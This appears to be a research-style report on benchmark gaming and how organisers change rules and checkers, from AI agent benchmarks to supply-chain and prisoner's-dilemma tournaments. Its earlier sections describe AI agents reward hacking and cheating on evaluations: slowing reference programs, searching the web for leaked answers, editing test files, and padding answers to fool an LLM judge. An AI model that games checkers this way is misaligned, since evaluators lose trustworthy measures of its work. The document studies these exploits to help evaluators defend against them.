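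2. An agent called the fixer studies the successful exploit and edits a copy of the checker to block it. If the fixer judges that the hacker actually solved the task, it leaves the checker alone.
3. The solver attempts the task honestly under the edited checker. If it passes, the edit stays. If it fails, the loop discards the edit, and the fixer tries again with a record of what went wrong.

The loop runs for up to ten such rounds. In its full version, the hacker can read the checker's code in most rounds, which helps a weaker model find flaws that a stronger one might find without the code. Fixers working on different tasks can also share repairs through a common store, which is useful when many tasks rely on the same scoring code.

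### Results on KernelBench

In KernelBench, a model writes kernels, which are programs for graphics processors, and is scored by how much faster they run than a reference program. Zhong and colleagues ran the loop on 100 KernelBench tasks, with Google's Gemini 3 Flash as both hacker and fixer. All 100 tasks use the same scoring code, so the researchers evaluated the repaired checker on only one, square matrix multiplication.

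They collected 15 known types of exploit from public reports and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to carry them out, which produced 133 attacks. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 also made 49 attacks each without hints. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded and the percentage of honest programs that the checker accepted.

| Checker | Known exploits (Gemini) | Gemini's own attacks | Claude's own attacks | Honest Gemini programs | Honest Claude programs |
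|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62 | 76 | 61 | 98 | 90 |
| Full loop, before correction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full loop, after correction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 98 | 92 |
| Loop without code access or shared repairs | 52 | 20 | 61 | 98 | 90 |

Before correction, the final checker blocked every attack but also rejected every honest program. To save computing time, the researchers had used KernelBench's reference program instead of a solver agent. The task instructions demonstrate a standard method for adding custom graphics code, but the reference program never uses it, so it still passed when the fixers blocked that method along with the exploits.

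After the run, the researchers showed a fixer one honest program that the checker had rejected and asked for the smallest change that would let it pass. With this change, the checker accepted honest work again and still let none of the test attacks through. But when the researchers applied the same change to the checker from iteration 5, the success rate of Gemini's own attacks rose from 0% to 61%. By iteration 8, other repairs had closed the gap that the change opened.

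A repair that rejects honest work can also distort a ranking. At iteration 11, the uncorrected checker accepted 94% of Gemini's honest programs but only 22% of Claude's. The two models tended to use Nvidia's matrix library in different ways, and the new checks broke Claude's usual approach. A leaderboard using that checker would have put Gemini far ahead for a reason unrelated to the speed of its programs.

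That version was a partial improvement. A fixer had tested a repair from the common store, found that it broke honest code, and narrowed it. Later imports from the store overwrote the correction. Shared repairs can therefore spread mistakes between tasks, much as a shared record can spread cheats between agents.

### What 0% covers

Zhong and colleagues generated the attack programs once and graded them under each version of the checker, so the fall from 62% to 0% comes from the change in scoring. They argue that new attacks would have been no different, because the attackers never saw the checker or learned whether an attack had passed.

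Entrants in a public contest usually see their scores and can use them to adapt. Shao and colleagues describe a case from EdgeBench, another agent benchmark, in which an agent worked out hidden target values from the errors reported over more than 400 submissions. The 0% figure doesn't cover this kind of attacker.

It also depends on the threshold for a successful attack, which was a reported speedup of at least 12 times. An exploit that made a program look twice as fast would have counted as a failure, even though a false gain of that size could decide first place in a close contest.

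A set of 49 attacks can also miss a rare flaw. If a checker still accepted one attack in 100, 49 independent attacks would all fail 61% of the time.

There is also direct evidence that the test attacks missed some exploits. The loop's own hacker kept finding new ones over 14 iterations, even after the success rate of the test attacks reached 0%. On another KernelBench task, a hacker that could read the checker's code slowed down the reference program instead of speeding up its own, and the checker reported a speedup of 93,862 times. Attackers without access to the code did not find this approach in 49 attempts.

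The loop's "robust" rating is even less reliable. In the version without code access or shared repairs, the hacker gave up after two iterations, but 61% of Claude's attacks still worked, the same share as before the repairs.

Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the loop can fix only the exploits its hacker finds. They consider this less worrying when the hacker and the agents under test belong to the same generation of models, since both are likely to find similar exploits. That argument applies better to a developer testing its own model than to an open contest, where entrants use many different models and people can contribute ideas.

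### A harder case and the cost

The loop was less successful on 77 tasks from Terminal-Bench, which vary much more than KernelBench's. After the repairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro's own attacks succeeded 17% of the time, down from 39%. Its success rate with eight known exploits, all devised by people, fell only from 50% to 39%. The most effective of these exploits still worked in 73% of attempts, down from 87%.

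Even though this run used a solver agent, the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 76% to 65%. In one task, which asked agents to debug a statistical model, the fixer added a comparison with a reference calculation. This blocked agents that faked the result, but it also rejected honest solutions that had changed the formula in a reasonable way. The solver's one successful attempt per repair shows only that some honest solution still passes. An organiser could reduce this problem by keeping a varied set of honest solutions and running them all after each repair.

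Some tasks can't be adequately repaired by changing the checker alone. One required agents to delete a file securely by overwriting it several times. From inside the test environment, the result looks the same as ordinary deletion, so the organisers would have to change the environment or drop the task.

Zhong and colleagues estimate that they spent about $5,000 on model use for all the repairs, comparisons and tests. The main KernelBench experiments also ran for about 48 hours on a server with eight graphics processors. Many organisers could afford this once, but they would need to repeat at least part of the work as stronger models appeared.

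### Where gaming goes after a repair

Wang and colleagues tested for displacement directly. They had a coding agent repair the benchmarks, tried the original exploits again, and then ran BenchJack on the repaired versions. The original exploits almost always failed, but new attacks often succeeded. The repairs cut the exploitable share of tasks by more than half on only four benchmarks, and SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable.

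Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the benchmarks' original designs. The four benchmarks that improved had features such as strong separation between agent and checker. When an agent can modify the environment in which the checker runs, blocking one kind of interference leaves many others possible.

Three rounds of attack and repair on those four benchmarks reduced the exploitable share from nearly 100% to under 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. Repeated repair can therefore remove the exploits that one attacker finds. But the researchers had chosen these benchmarks because the first repair worked well on them. Both the attacker and the repairer also ran on Anthropic's Claude Code, and a different attacker might have found more exploits.

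Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* reports that, in ordinary use of the benchmark, "even when we patch known exploits, new ones emerge", and that the new ones are often harder to detect. Some programs called existing library functions instead of doing the work themselves. Some did nothing and received credit for a correct answer left in memory. Others did their work where the timer could not measure it. The announcement does not report how common each kind of exploit was before and after a repair.

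It recommends comparing a program's running time with the limits of the hardware, a test that doesn't require knowing the exploit. On one Nvidia processor, multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes at least 0.138 milliseconds, so a shorter measured time must be wrong. The test misses some false results, because a program that slows down the reference can run at a plausible speed itself and still show a very large speedup.

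The AI company Poolside encountered a series of exploits while training a coding model. Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026) report in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro jumped by 20% over one weekend, to about 64%. Poolside became suspicious because the model's results on other benchmarks had not risen in the same way. A fast rise alone does not prove gaming, since OpenAI reports that leading models went from 23.3% to 80.3% on the benchmark's public tasks in eight months.

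SWE-Bench Pro takes its tasks from real software projects in which programmers have already made the required changes. Poolside found and closed several routes to those answers:

| Source of answers | Poolside's response | What agents still did |
|---|---|---|
| Later changes left in the task's own files | Removed the later history | Looked for the project on GitHub |
| The public project on GitHub | Blocked the site for agents | Tried web archives, package registries and other code sites |
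| The wider web | Did not block it entirely, because many tasks need network access | Continued to search for solutions |

Blocking GitHub was difficult because the benchmark's own software needed the site to install components, and agents had legitimate reasons to read code there. Adams and colleagues still found that the block worked for the SWE-bench family. They conclude that benchmark design alone can't prevent this kind of gaming while agents have network access.

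The sequence is good evidence that agents had alternatives, but weaker evidence that each repair made them switch from one source to the next. Adams and colleagues do not report how many searches agents made before and after each repair, and their examples come from several benchmarks. Some agents may have been using the other sources all along. Some searches also failed, so false credit may have fallen even though agents kept trying.

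Poolside then added an instruction not to use online solutions to the specific task or copy answers from the project's history. In early tests, this reduced the gaming but did not end it. The instruction also made it easier to judge later whether an agent had cheated, because the agent could no longer have misunderstood what counted as cheating. Some cases were still unclear. On a Terminal-Bench graphics task, for example, an agent took ideas from a published program that solved a similar problem, as a good programmer might.

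CAISI's transcripts likewise show that blocking a trick may not stop agents from trying it. Several models edited the test files on SWE-bench Verified, although the scoring system restores those files before grading. Every model CAISI examined on Cybench, a set of security puzzles, tried at least once to guess an answer, but none succeeded. An organiser who counted only successful exploits would wrongly conclude that agents had stopped trying.

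In response to its findings, CAISI planned to adopt a new version of CVE-Bench whose developers had closed several loopholes. It also began updating how it ran SWE-bench Verified, where agents had used internet access meant for installing software to find newer code. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes such changes and advises other evaluators to search transcripts for cheating. Hamin and Edelman also recommend clear rules in task prompts and common standards for what agents may use. CAISI has not reported cheating rates before and after these changes, so their effect is unknown.

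### An agent that trained against the checker

In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) at Meta report an agent that learned from a checker's verdicts, unlike the attackers in Zhong and colleagues' final tests. Their benchmark simulates a smartphone, where agents handle messages, calendars and other apps. Its checker compares each action that changes something with a reference solution, and uses a language model to judge free text such as the content of a message.

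The researchers used this checker as the reward function in training. On search tasks, which require only one final answer, the agent learned to fill its answer with increasingly complex code that contained no useful information but confused the language-model judge into accepting the answer. The researchers then added a task-independent check on the answer's style. In follow-up training runs, the check stopped this exploit and they saw no further reward hacking.

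This is stronger evidence than regrading the old answers would have been, because an agent in training had the chance to find another flaw. But it covers only the follow-up runs, and Froger and colleagues do not report how many there were or how long they lasted. A longer run or a different learning method might have produced another exploit.

Gaia2's checker agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 runs and accepted 95% of the runs that people had marked as successful. Those runs came from models attempting the benchmark, so the checker could still be vulnerable to an agent that has trained to exploit it. The exploit appeared in tasks for a single agent, although Gaia2 also includes tasks in which several agents work together.

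### CoreWars: gaming or good play

In CoreWars, players write programs called warriors that fight inside a simulated computer's memory. In a Terminal-Bench task, an agent has to write a warrior, and the checker runs it against a set of opponents. Shao and colleagues found that the warrior fought each opponent for 100 consecutive rounds. The matches had no random variation, and a small store of data carried over from round to round.

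The agent, Claude Opus 4.8, designed its warrior around this schedule. The warrior alternated between two prepared strategies in the early rounds, recorded which one won, and used the better one for the rest of the block. The agent had tuned the warrior using the exact command that the checker would run.

Shao and colleagues classify this as exploiting a loophole. In their view, the task was meant to measure the ability to design one robust warrior, and this warrior would do worse against a different opponent or without the stored data.

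The warrior's behaviour can reasonably be defended, since it did not tamper with the checker or claim a false win. Strategies for repeated games, such as tit for tat, commonly react to an opponent's earlier play. If the organisers intended to allow memory between rounds, choosing a strategy after a few trials looks like good play. Tuning the two strategies to known opponents is harder to defend, because success might then depend on a schedule that no other contest would share.

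The organisers could tell these explanations apart by running the same warrior in 100-round blocks against opponents the agent had never seen. If the warrior still picked the better strategy and won, it would have shown a useful ability to adapt. If it lost its advantage, the original score would mostly have reflected the fixed set of opponents. Shao and colleagues do not report such a test, so the size of any false gain is unknown.

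They recommend varying the opponents and random settings, and clearing the stored data between rounds. Varying the opponents would test whether a strategy works more widely while keeping the task much the same. Clearing the data would stop warriors from learning during a match, which would change the task if the organisers had meant to allow such learning. If the settings are random, the benchmark also needs to limit attempts or average scores over many matches. In an EdgeBench task based on the game NetHack, an agent without a fixed random setting collected lucky results over 311 tries.

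## Rule changes between editions of tournaments for programmed agents

Before language models, people wrote the agents that competed in tournaments, and they had months to rewrite them between editions. These tournaments show how developers respond to a new rule when they have time to study it. One of the best documented is the supply-chain Trading Agent Competition. After its first edition in 2003, the organisers changed the rules to stop a tactic that had dominated the game.

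### The supply-chain game

*Strategic Interactions in the TAC 2003 Supply Chain Tournament*, by Estelle, Vorobeychik and colleagues, describes the 2003 version of a game in which six agents each run a company that assembles personal computers. Over 220 simulated days of 15 seconds each, an agent buys processors, motherboards, memory and hard disks from eight suppliers, assembles up to 16 models of computer and bids for customers' orders. Its score is its total profit, and unsold stock is worth nothing at the end.

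In 2003, suppliers set their prices by a fixed formula:

price = base price × (1 − 0.5 × free capacity / total capacity),

where both capacities cover the period up to the delivery date. On the first day, called day 0, suppliers have no orders and all their capacity is free, so every component costs half its base price. Components never become cheaper than that. Customers would pay at most between 75% and 125% of the combined base price of a computer's parts, so an agent that bought its parts at 50% could expect a good profit unless the market was badly oversupplied.

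Each agent therefore had a reason to order heavily on day 0, but if every agent did so, they could all lose money. They ordered before they knew how many computers customers would want, and average demand could start anywhere between 80 and 320 requests a day. When demand was low, they had to cut prices to sell what they had made. An agent that held back alone was still worse off, because its rivals' orders used up the suppliers' capacity and raised the price of whatever it bought later. The suppliers also handled requests in random order, so luck in the first few seconds could affect the whole game.

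The tactic spread during the 2003 tournament. In its first qualifying game, an agent called TacTex asked every supplier for 8,000 of each component. By the second seeding round, most agents were buying aggressively on day 0. The game server published a log of every agent's actions after each game, so entrants could learn the tactic from these logs, though some may have worked it out from the rules. Nobody discussed it on the competition's message boards. In one semi-final heat, all six agents bought heavily and lost money, with average losses between $4.8 million and $29.9 million in the game's currency.

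Estelle and colleagues had designed their agent, Deep Maize, to adjust to demand during the game. For the later rounds, they gave it a way to block the other agents. On day 0 it asked each supplier for 85,000 units of each component, equal to 170 days of production, for delivery by day 30. The suppliers could not deliver that many in time, but they reserved capacity while waiting for a reply, so agents whose requests came later in the queue got no useful offers. Deep Maize then accepted only a small part of what it had requested.

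Blocking also appears to have helped the agents that were blocked. TacTex, Botticelli and WhiteBear had all been in the loss-making heat. In the final, where Deep Maize blocked them, TacTex and Botticelli made a profit and WhiteBear lost less than before. This comparison is weak evidence on its own because the final had different opponents and different demand, but Estelle and colleagues later ran controlled simulations in which blocking also raised profits across the field.

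### The 2004 rules and the entrants' response

Buying components on day 0 had become so important that it distracted from the skills the competition was meant to study, such as scheduling a factory and managing stock as new information arrived. For 2004 the organisers changed the suppliers' pricing policy, divided the customer market into segments and charged agents for storing goods. Kiekintveld, Vorobeychik and Wellman report in *An Analysis of the 2004 Supply Chain Management Trading Agent Competition* that entrants still bought very heavily on day 0 in the qualifying round. The organisers then raised storage costs fivefold for the remaining rounds. Even so, in games without blocking, agents ordered 14% more components through day-0 requests than in 2003.

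The new pricing policy stopped Deep Maize's version of blocking by making the partial orders it relied on very expensive. But another agent, FreeAgent, found a version that still worked. In the final, it bought processors cheaply on day 0 along with everyone else, and used its requests for other components only to block its rivals. It later paid about 88% of the base price for those components, while its rivals paid between 61% and 71%. But processors made up about half the cost of a computer's parts, and FreeAgent also sold its computers at high prices. It won with an average profit of $10.3 million.

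The agents that finished second and third had a backup plan to order again on day 1, when most capacity was still free. Botticelli rejected the offers it received on day 0 and bought most of its supplies much later. Deep Maize, the blocker of 2003, ended up with processors but too few of the other parts, and finished fifth with an average loss of $5.1 million. The 2004 final thus still depended heavily on what agents did in the first two days, although the organisers had changed the rules to prevent this.

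### Predicting the effect of a rule by simulation

Agents might have bought even more without storage costs, so the 14% increase does not show that the costs had no effect or increased buying. To measure their effect, researchers would need to vary only the storage cost.

Vorobeychik, Kiekintveld and Wellman (2006), in *Empirical Mechanism Design*, developed a method for this kind of problem. Mechanism design is the study of how to choose rules so that self-interested participants produce a desired result. The method is empirical because it estimates the agents' payoffs from simulated games, which is useful when a game is too complex to solve mathematically. The same three researchers give the details and numbers in their analysis of the 2004 tournament. Their procedure has five steps:

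1. Choose one rule to vary and a result to aim for. They varied the storage cost, θ, and wanted total day-0 buying to stay below a limit. Since one value of θ can produce several equilibria, they counted it as a success only if buying stayed below the limit in all of them.
2. Reduce each agent's strategy to a few options. All six agents ran the Deep Maize program and differed only in the size of their day-0 orders. Each multiplied a standard order of 11,800 units per supplier and component by 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2 or 1.5. The sum of the six multipliers measures total early buying, and a sum of 3.0 commits about a third of the suppliers' capacity for the whole game.
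3. Simulate games for different strategy profiles, which are combinations of the six agents' choices. The researchers tested annual storage costs of 0, 50, 100, 150 and 200%. For each, they began with ten random profiles and played each profile five to ten times.
4. Estimate which profiles are close to a Nash equilibrium. For each profile, they calculated the most that any agent could gain by switching to another option they had tested. They then ran more games to test switches from the profiles that looked most stable, and repeated this 12 to 32 times for each storage cost. As a check, they also fitted three statistical models to the payoffs from the random profiles and found the equilibria of those models.
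5. Read off the total day-0 buying in the most stable profiles. This is the prediction for that storage cost.

A single game takes 55 minutes, so Kiekintveld and colleagues needed six months to run 2,670 games, which covered only about 10% of the possible profiles.

In all the estimates, higher storage costs reduced early buying. At the storage cost used in the 2004 final, the predicted total was about 3.0 to 4.5, or roughly a third to a half of all capacity. The real agents bought somewhat more than the upper estimate. Heavy day-0 buying was therefore a rational response to the new rules, even though storage costs made it less attractive.

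The researchers then asked whether any storage cost would have brought the total below 2.0, a level still higher than they wanted. Extending the trend in a straight line suggested that 320% would be enough. When they simulated that cost, however, the total was between 2.7 and 3.3, only slightly lower than at 200%, and agents almost always lost money. Vorobeychik and colleagues conclude that no reasonable storage cost was likely to work. The survey *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024) likewise reports that higher costs reduced early buying but that no reasonable setting removed the problem.

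An organiser who had tested storage costs only up to 200% and extrapolated the trend would have chosen 320%, which would have made the game unprofitable without fixing it. One likely reason for the weak effect is that agents pay storage only on goods they hold, so they can order components on day 0, when prices are lowest, and have them delivered in stages.

The study also has limits. All the simulated agents shared one program, and none could block its rivals the way FreeAgent did. The researchers treated a profile as stable if no agent was known to gain more than $2.5 million by switching, which is more than the $1.6 million that separated first and second place in the 2004 final. Some profiles they never simulated may also be stable. The result applies only to storage costs, so it does not show whether a different pricing formula would have worked.

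Later researchers have automated more of the process. *Learning Bayesian Game Families, with Application to Mechanism Design* (2025) describes a procedure that treats choosing a rule as a general search problem. A program proposes a setting, estimates the resulting equilibrium and uses that estimate to choose the next setting.

### Axelrod's two tournaments

The iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players meet for many rounds, has a longer tournament history. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs to a tournament in which each program played all the others and the highest total score won. Tit for tat, the reciprocating strategy described earlier, won that tournament and the next one.

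Axelrod changed what entrants knew about the length of a match. In the first tournament, they knew that every match would last 200 moves. In the second, each move had a 0.346% chance of being the last, which gave a match an even chance of ending within 200 moves. This removed the known last round, because knowing which round is last in theory undermines cooperation from the start. The new rule also made another round far more likely than it has to be for tit for tat to be a best response to itself.

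Theory predicts more cooperation in Axelrod's second tournament, because entrants no longer knew how long each game would last, but the results are poor evidence of the new rule's effect. Entrants had also seen Axelrod's analysis of the first tournament and knew that tit for tat had won it, and the field had grown from 14 entries to 62. Tit for tat's second win shows little about the new rule, because it had already won when entrants knew the length.

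### Noise in the 2004 and 2005 revivals

Two conferences recreated Axelrod's tournaments in 2004 and 2005. *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007) describes two changes to the rules. Some of the contests added noise, a small chance that a program's chosen move would be switched to the opposite one. Researchers could also enter more than one program.

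Noise is a problem for tit for tat because a single accidental defection starts a cycle of retaliation. Rogers and colleagues, who entered for the University of Southampton, measured this effect in 200-round matches among a fixed set of 18 programs. With a 10% chance of error, tit for tat's average fell from 2.65 points a round to 2.25, the average for two players choosing at random. Tit for tat dropped from fourth place to sixth. A program that always defects rose from 15th to fifth, and one that always cooperates fell from tenth to last.

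This experiment isolates one rule change, because the programs were the same in both versions. It cannot show how people would have redesigned their programs for a noisy tournament. Southampton responded to the new rules by building a team of programs.

### How Southampton's programs worked together

The programs could not communicate outside the game, so they recognised one another by prearranged sequences of opening moves. One program in each team was the leader, and the others were helpers. When a helper met its leader, the helper cooperated and the leader defected, which gave the leader the highest possible score. Helpers cooperated with one another and defected against outsiders, which lowered the scores of the leader's rivals. The leader played tit for tat against outsiders.

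Noise made recognition difficult, because one wrong move could spoil a code. If each move has a 10% chance of error, two programs that each play a three-move code will both play it correctly only 53% of the time. Longer codes are less likely to match an outsider's moves by accident, but they're more likely to contain an error and leave fewer rounds to exploit.

The team addressed this with error-correcting codes, which add extra symbols to a message so that the receiver can repair mistakes. In 2004 they used a seven-move code that could correct one error, which raised the chance of recognition to 72%. A 15-move code that could correct three errors raised it to 89% in 2005.

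Rogers and colleagues tested the longer code by adding small teams to their 18 programs. The scores below are average points per round in games with a 10% chance of error.

| Team size, including leader | Leader's score | Best outsider's score | Tournaments won by the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.344 | 2.347 | 48% |
| 3 | 2.427 | 2.298 | 86% |
| 4 | 2.503 | 2.256 | 92% |
| 5 | 2.568 | 2.218 | 96% |

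Tit for tat came sixth in this field without helpers, but a leader that played tit for tat against outsiders won almost every time when it had four helpers. The University of Southampton (2004) announced the 2004 victory and quoted a team member as saying that their solution "beats the standard tit-for-tat strategy". The leader still used that strategy against everyone outside the team, so the solution beat it by changing the opponents that the leader faced.

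### Why the prize for the best single entry mattered

A helper's sacrifice makes sense only because the winner is the single program with the highest score. Under the payoffs described earlier, the pair's combined score falls when one teammate exploits the other. If the organisers had ranked teams by their average score, helpers would have done better to cooperate with their leader on equal terms.

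Scoring teams by their average would not have removed all of Southampton's advantage in noisy tournaments. In the experiments with five team members, the whole team averaged 2.35, above the 2.22 scored by the best program outside the team. Programs that recognise one another can ignore accidental defections, while programs that don't tend to retaliate. In tournaments without noise, programs can keep cooperating without recognising one another, and those that sacrifice their own score to help a teammate usually do badly.

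One proposal for discouraging teams is to hold repeated tournaments and remove low-scoring programs after each, on the assumption that a team's helpers will go first. Other researchers had found such formats moderately effective without noise. Rogers and colleagues tested them with noise and a five-member team, which won 96% of ordinary tournaments. When they removed the program with the lowest total score over all the tournaments so far, the team won every time, because its helpers ranked just below its leader and programs outside the team were removed instead. When they removed the lowest scorer in the latest tournament only, luck played a larger part and the team won 55% of the time.

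The 2004 result also depended partly on how many helper programs the organisers accepted. The tournament set no limit, and Southampton entered four teams of 28. In *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Slany and Kienreich point out that these 112 programs were just over half of the 223 participants. They had entered teams of their own, including one with more than 10,000 copies of a helper, but the organisers admitted only one copy. Slany and Kienreich estimate that 100 more helpers would have put their best program first, 43% ahead of Southampton's.

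Teams can also affect how programs outside the team rank against each other. In the 2004 contest without noise, the best program outside Southampton's teams was GRIM, which cooperates until its opponent defects and then defects for the rest of the match. Slany and Kienreich's solo program finished seven points behind it, out of about 100,600. They attribute GRIM's high place to the large number of Southampton programs that always defected against outsiders. GRIM stopped cooperating with these programs at once, while the solo program lost points by trying to restore cooperation. GRIM had also played 0.92% more games, enough to account for its lead.

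For 2005 the organisers limited each institution to 20 programs. The limit made teams smaller, but many more researchers entered teams after seeing the 2004 results. In the contest without noise, members of three different teams took three of the top four places. Slany and Kienreich won it with a leader and 20 helpers. Southampton won the noisy contest again, although its lead over the best outsider fell from 13% to 5%.

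### Can organisers detect hidden teams?

One 2005 contest allowed only one program per team. Such a rule works only if organisers can tell when programs entered as independent are working together. Slany and Kienreich prove that no general method can do this, even with access to the programs' source code.

In a simple form of collusion, one program defects and the other cooperates on each of the j moves that follow the first i. The question is whether two given programs will do this for given values of i and j. The proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop running. Alan Turing proved that no method can do this for every program.

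A perfect collusion detector can't exist, because it would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. For any program M, one can build a player that first runs M and makes no moves while it runs. If M stops, the player cooperates i times and then defects j times. When this player is paired with one that always cooperates, the two fit the definition of collusion only if M stops, so the detector could be used to determine whether M stops.

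The proof matters little for a real tournament, where matches have a fixed length and organisers can limit the time for each move. They can run the match, or many matches if the programs use randomness, and look for the pattern. A player that never finishes its first move loses. Although the proof rules out a method that works for every possible program, it leaves room for checks that catch most of the teams people actually enter.

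Deciding what a pattern means is a bigger practical difficulty. Under Slany and Kienreich's definition, a program that always defects and one that always cooperates would count as colluding even if their programmers had never met. Slany and Kienreich also suspected collusion, probably wrongly, in the 2005 contest for single entries. Two programs near the bottom of the table kept cooperating with the winner while it defected against them, as helpers would. But they behaved the same way towards Slany and Kienreich's own program, which had no arrangement with them. That program and the winner both tried to restore cooperation after accidental breakdowns, which probably triggered the odd response.

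Identity checks can fail too. Slany and Kienreich submitted some of their 2004 programs under the name of an invented student, with deliberate spelling mistakes in the email. The organisers apparently never noticed, and one of these programs came fifth in a 2005 contest. An organiser who limits entries per team therefore needs to verify entrants' identities as well as examine how their programs play.

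### Fair play or a different contest

Slany and Kienreich argue that the teams had not cheated, because the call for entries explicitly allowed cooperating programs. Rogers and colleagues say that the organisers invited researchers to enter more than one program. This is a strong defence of openly declared teams, but not of entries under a false name. Slany and Kienreich also argue that teams make the game more realistic, since people often treat one another according to their existing relationships.

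The objection is that the tournament no longer measured how well a strategy does against varied, unknown opponents, which was Axelrod's original aim. Slany and Kienreich concede that secret signals between programs are "not in keeping with the original IPD [iterated prisoner's dilemma] idea". Southampton's success showed skill in signalling through noise and organising a team, but it is poor evidence that the leader's strategy would do well against unknown opponents.

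Both arguments can be right, because one is about the entrants' conduct and the other is about what the score means. The organisers redefined the task by allowing teams, so the wins in 2004 and 2005 are not comparable with tit for tat's wins in Axelrod's tournaments. Noise changed the game less fundamentally, because a program playing alone still had to work out how to deal with an unknown opponent. Running separate contests for teams and single entries, as the organisers did in 2005, keeps the meaning of each score clear, provided that no hidden teams enter the single-entry contest.

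### What else changed between editions

These tournaments are good evidence that people look for new ways to win after a rule change, but they rarely show how much of the difference in results came from the rule, because the entrants changed too. Only two of the six agents in the 2004 supply-chain final, Botticelli and Deep Maize, had reached the final in 2003. A different set of entrants might have bought more or less on day 0 under either set of rules.

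Returning entrants had also learned from the previous edition. In 2003, many supply-chain teams discovered the value of day-0 buying only during the tournament, but in 2004 they could plan for it from the start. This may explain why early buying rose by 14% even though storage costs discouraged it. The spread of teams in the prisoner's dilemma is a clearer case of learning, because Rogers and colleagues link it directly to the 2004 result.

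Organisers also tended to change several rules together. The 2004 supply-chain game had a new pricing policy, new customer segments and storage costs that rose partway through the tournament. The 2004 prisoner's dilemma revival introduced both noise and multiple entries. The final results can't show the effect of each change on its own.

Researchers can separate some of these influences by running old programs under the new rules and new programs under the old ones. For example, if the old programs also buy less on day 0 when storage costs rise, new entrants cannot be the reason. These runs don't show how people redesign their programs in response to a rule. To measure that, organisers would need to assign entrants at random to different rules and give both groups the same time to prepare.

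An easier comparison is between editions with the same rules. The supply-chain game's design was stable from 2005, and *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the TAC Supply Chain Game*, by Jordan, Kiekintveld and Wellman, measures how agents progressed from 2005 to 2006. That progress gives a rough idea of how much agents' results shift from year to year without a rule change. Jordan et al. also warn that a tournament shows only one set of pairings among many, and that an agent's success depends on which opponents it meets.

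## Checker changes during live open contests

In 2026, organisers of several open contests changed their checkers, or how they enforced their rules, while agents were still competing. Much of the entrants' work was public, and they could respond within hours, whereas entrants in the tournaments described above had months to prepare because organisers changed the rules between editions.

These contests show how entrants behave when they can win a prize or set a record. They are weaker evidence that a rule change caused a change in behaviour, because no organiser kept any entrants on the old rule for comparison.

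### EinsteinArena's more precise checker

EinsteinArena's checkers are public, so agents can run them before submitting a solution. Bianchi and colleagues report that they often had to strengthen the checkers after agents exposed errors.

The best-documented change concerns the kissing-number problem, where agents first looked for a valid arrangement of 594 spheres. *EinsteinArena* (2026), by Together AI, the company behind the platform, gives most of the dates.

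| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 19 | EinsteinArena opens |
| April 8 | An agent called alpha_omega_agents submits a much better arrangement, but its spheres overlap slightly |
| Overnight, probably April 8–9 | The organisers make the checker more precise |
| About April 10 | Agents turn the nearly valid arrangement into an exact one |
| April 11 | Agents have a valid arrangement of 604 spheres |

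At first the checker calculated the overlap penalty in double-precision arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits. This was precise enough to compare early entries, but not to decide whether a nearly perfect arrangement was valid. Two spheres just touch when their centres are 2 apart. If they overlap by 10⁻²⁰, the computer rounds the distance to 2 and records no penalty. Rounding can also make a touching pair appear to overlap by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. The new arrangement had 17,088 pairs at or near contact, so these errors could add up to more than 10⁻¹².

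The organisers switched to arithmetic with 80 significant digits. For submissions made up of whole numbers, the platform now uses exact arithmetic, which has no rounding.

The agent KawaiiCorgi replaced the published penalty with a formula based on the dot product of two centres, found by multiplying their matching coordinates and adding the results. For touching spheres this product is exactly 2. KawaiiCorgi minimised the squared differences from 2, which a standard method called LSQR can do efficiently. This cut the overlap penalty to about 10⁻⁵⁰, from a starting value that Bianchi and colleagues give as 10⁻¹⁰ and Together AI gives as 10⁻¹³.

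After this refinement, most dot products were extremely close to whole numbers such as −2, 0 and 1. KawaiiCorgi took this as a sign of an underlying pattern and adjusted the arrangement to make the values exact. The result was provably valid, with a penalty of exactly zero.

The more precise checker was probably running before this last step. The old one could not have produced a score of 10⁻⁵⁰, because the smallest overlap it could register for a pair was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. However, KawaiiCorgi may have calculated that score itself, and neither account gives the hour of the change. The paper's appendices don't settle the order either, because they link each arrangement to an earlier one only by how similar the two are across 140 features.

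### Did the stricter checker redirect effort?

The new checker gave agents a reason to look for exact solutions. Under the old one, an arrangement whose spheres overlapped by 10⁻²⁰ could have a penalty of zero, so an agent might have stopped there. With 80 digits of precision, the same arrangement still had a penalty. An agent could keep shrinking that penalty by numerical refinement, but an exact arrangement would bring it to zero in one step.

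Other explanations fit the same events. Bianchi and colleagues say that KawaiiCorgi chose its own formula because the leaderboard's nonlinear score was awkward to optimise. The refinement then revealed the whole-number pattern, which an agent might have followed up under any checker. A mathematical record also requires an exact solution, whatever the leaderboard accepts.

Substitute formulas also appear where the organisers have reported no checker change. In *Human-AI Collaboration on Open Math Problems*, Kang describes using AI agents on another EinsteinArena problem, where the score is a ratio. Kang had the agents maximise the numerator minus λ times the denominator, updating λ at each step to the best ratio so far. Kang chose this method because it made improvements easier to find, and KawaiiCorgi's reason was much the same.

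Forum posts might help separate these explanations. Bianchi and colleagues sorted posts into categories by keyword, and about 34% of those on the kissing-number problem discussed hidden structure, such as repeated distances or coordinates close to whole numbers. Another category covered exact validity and the checker's precision. They did not break the categories down by date. Evidence that agents began discussing exact solutions only after the checker changed would support the idea that the change redirected them. If they were already doing so on April 8, the change probably mattered less.

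An experiment would give stronger evidence. Researchers could start many copies of the same agent from the arrangement submitted on April 8, randomly give half the old checker and half the new one, and count how many in each group tried to find exact coordinates.

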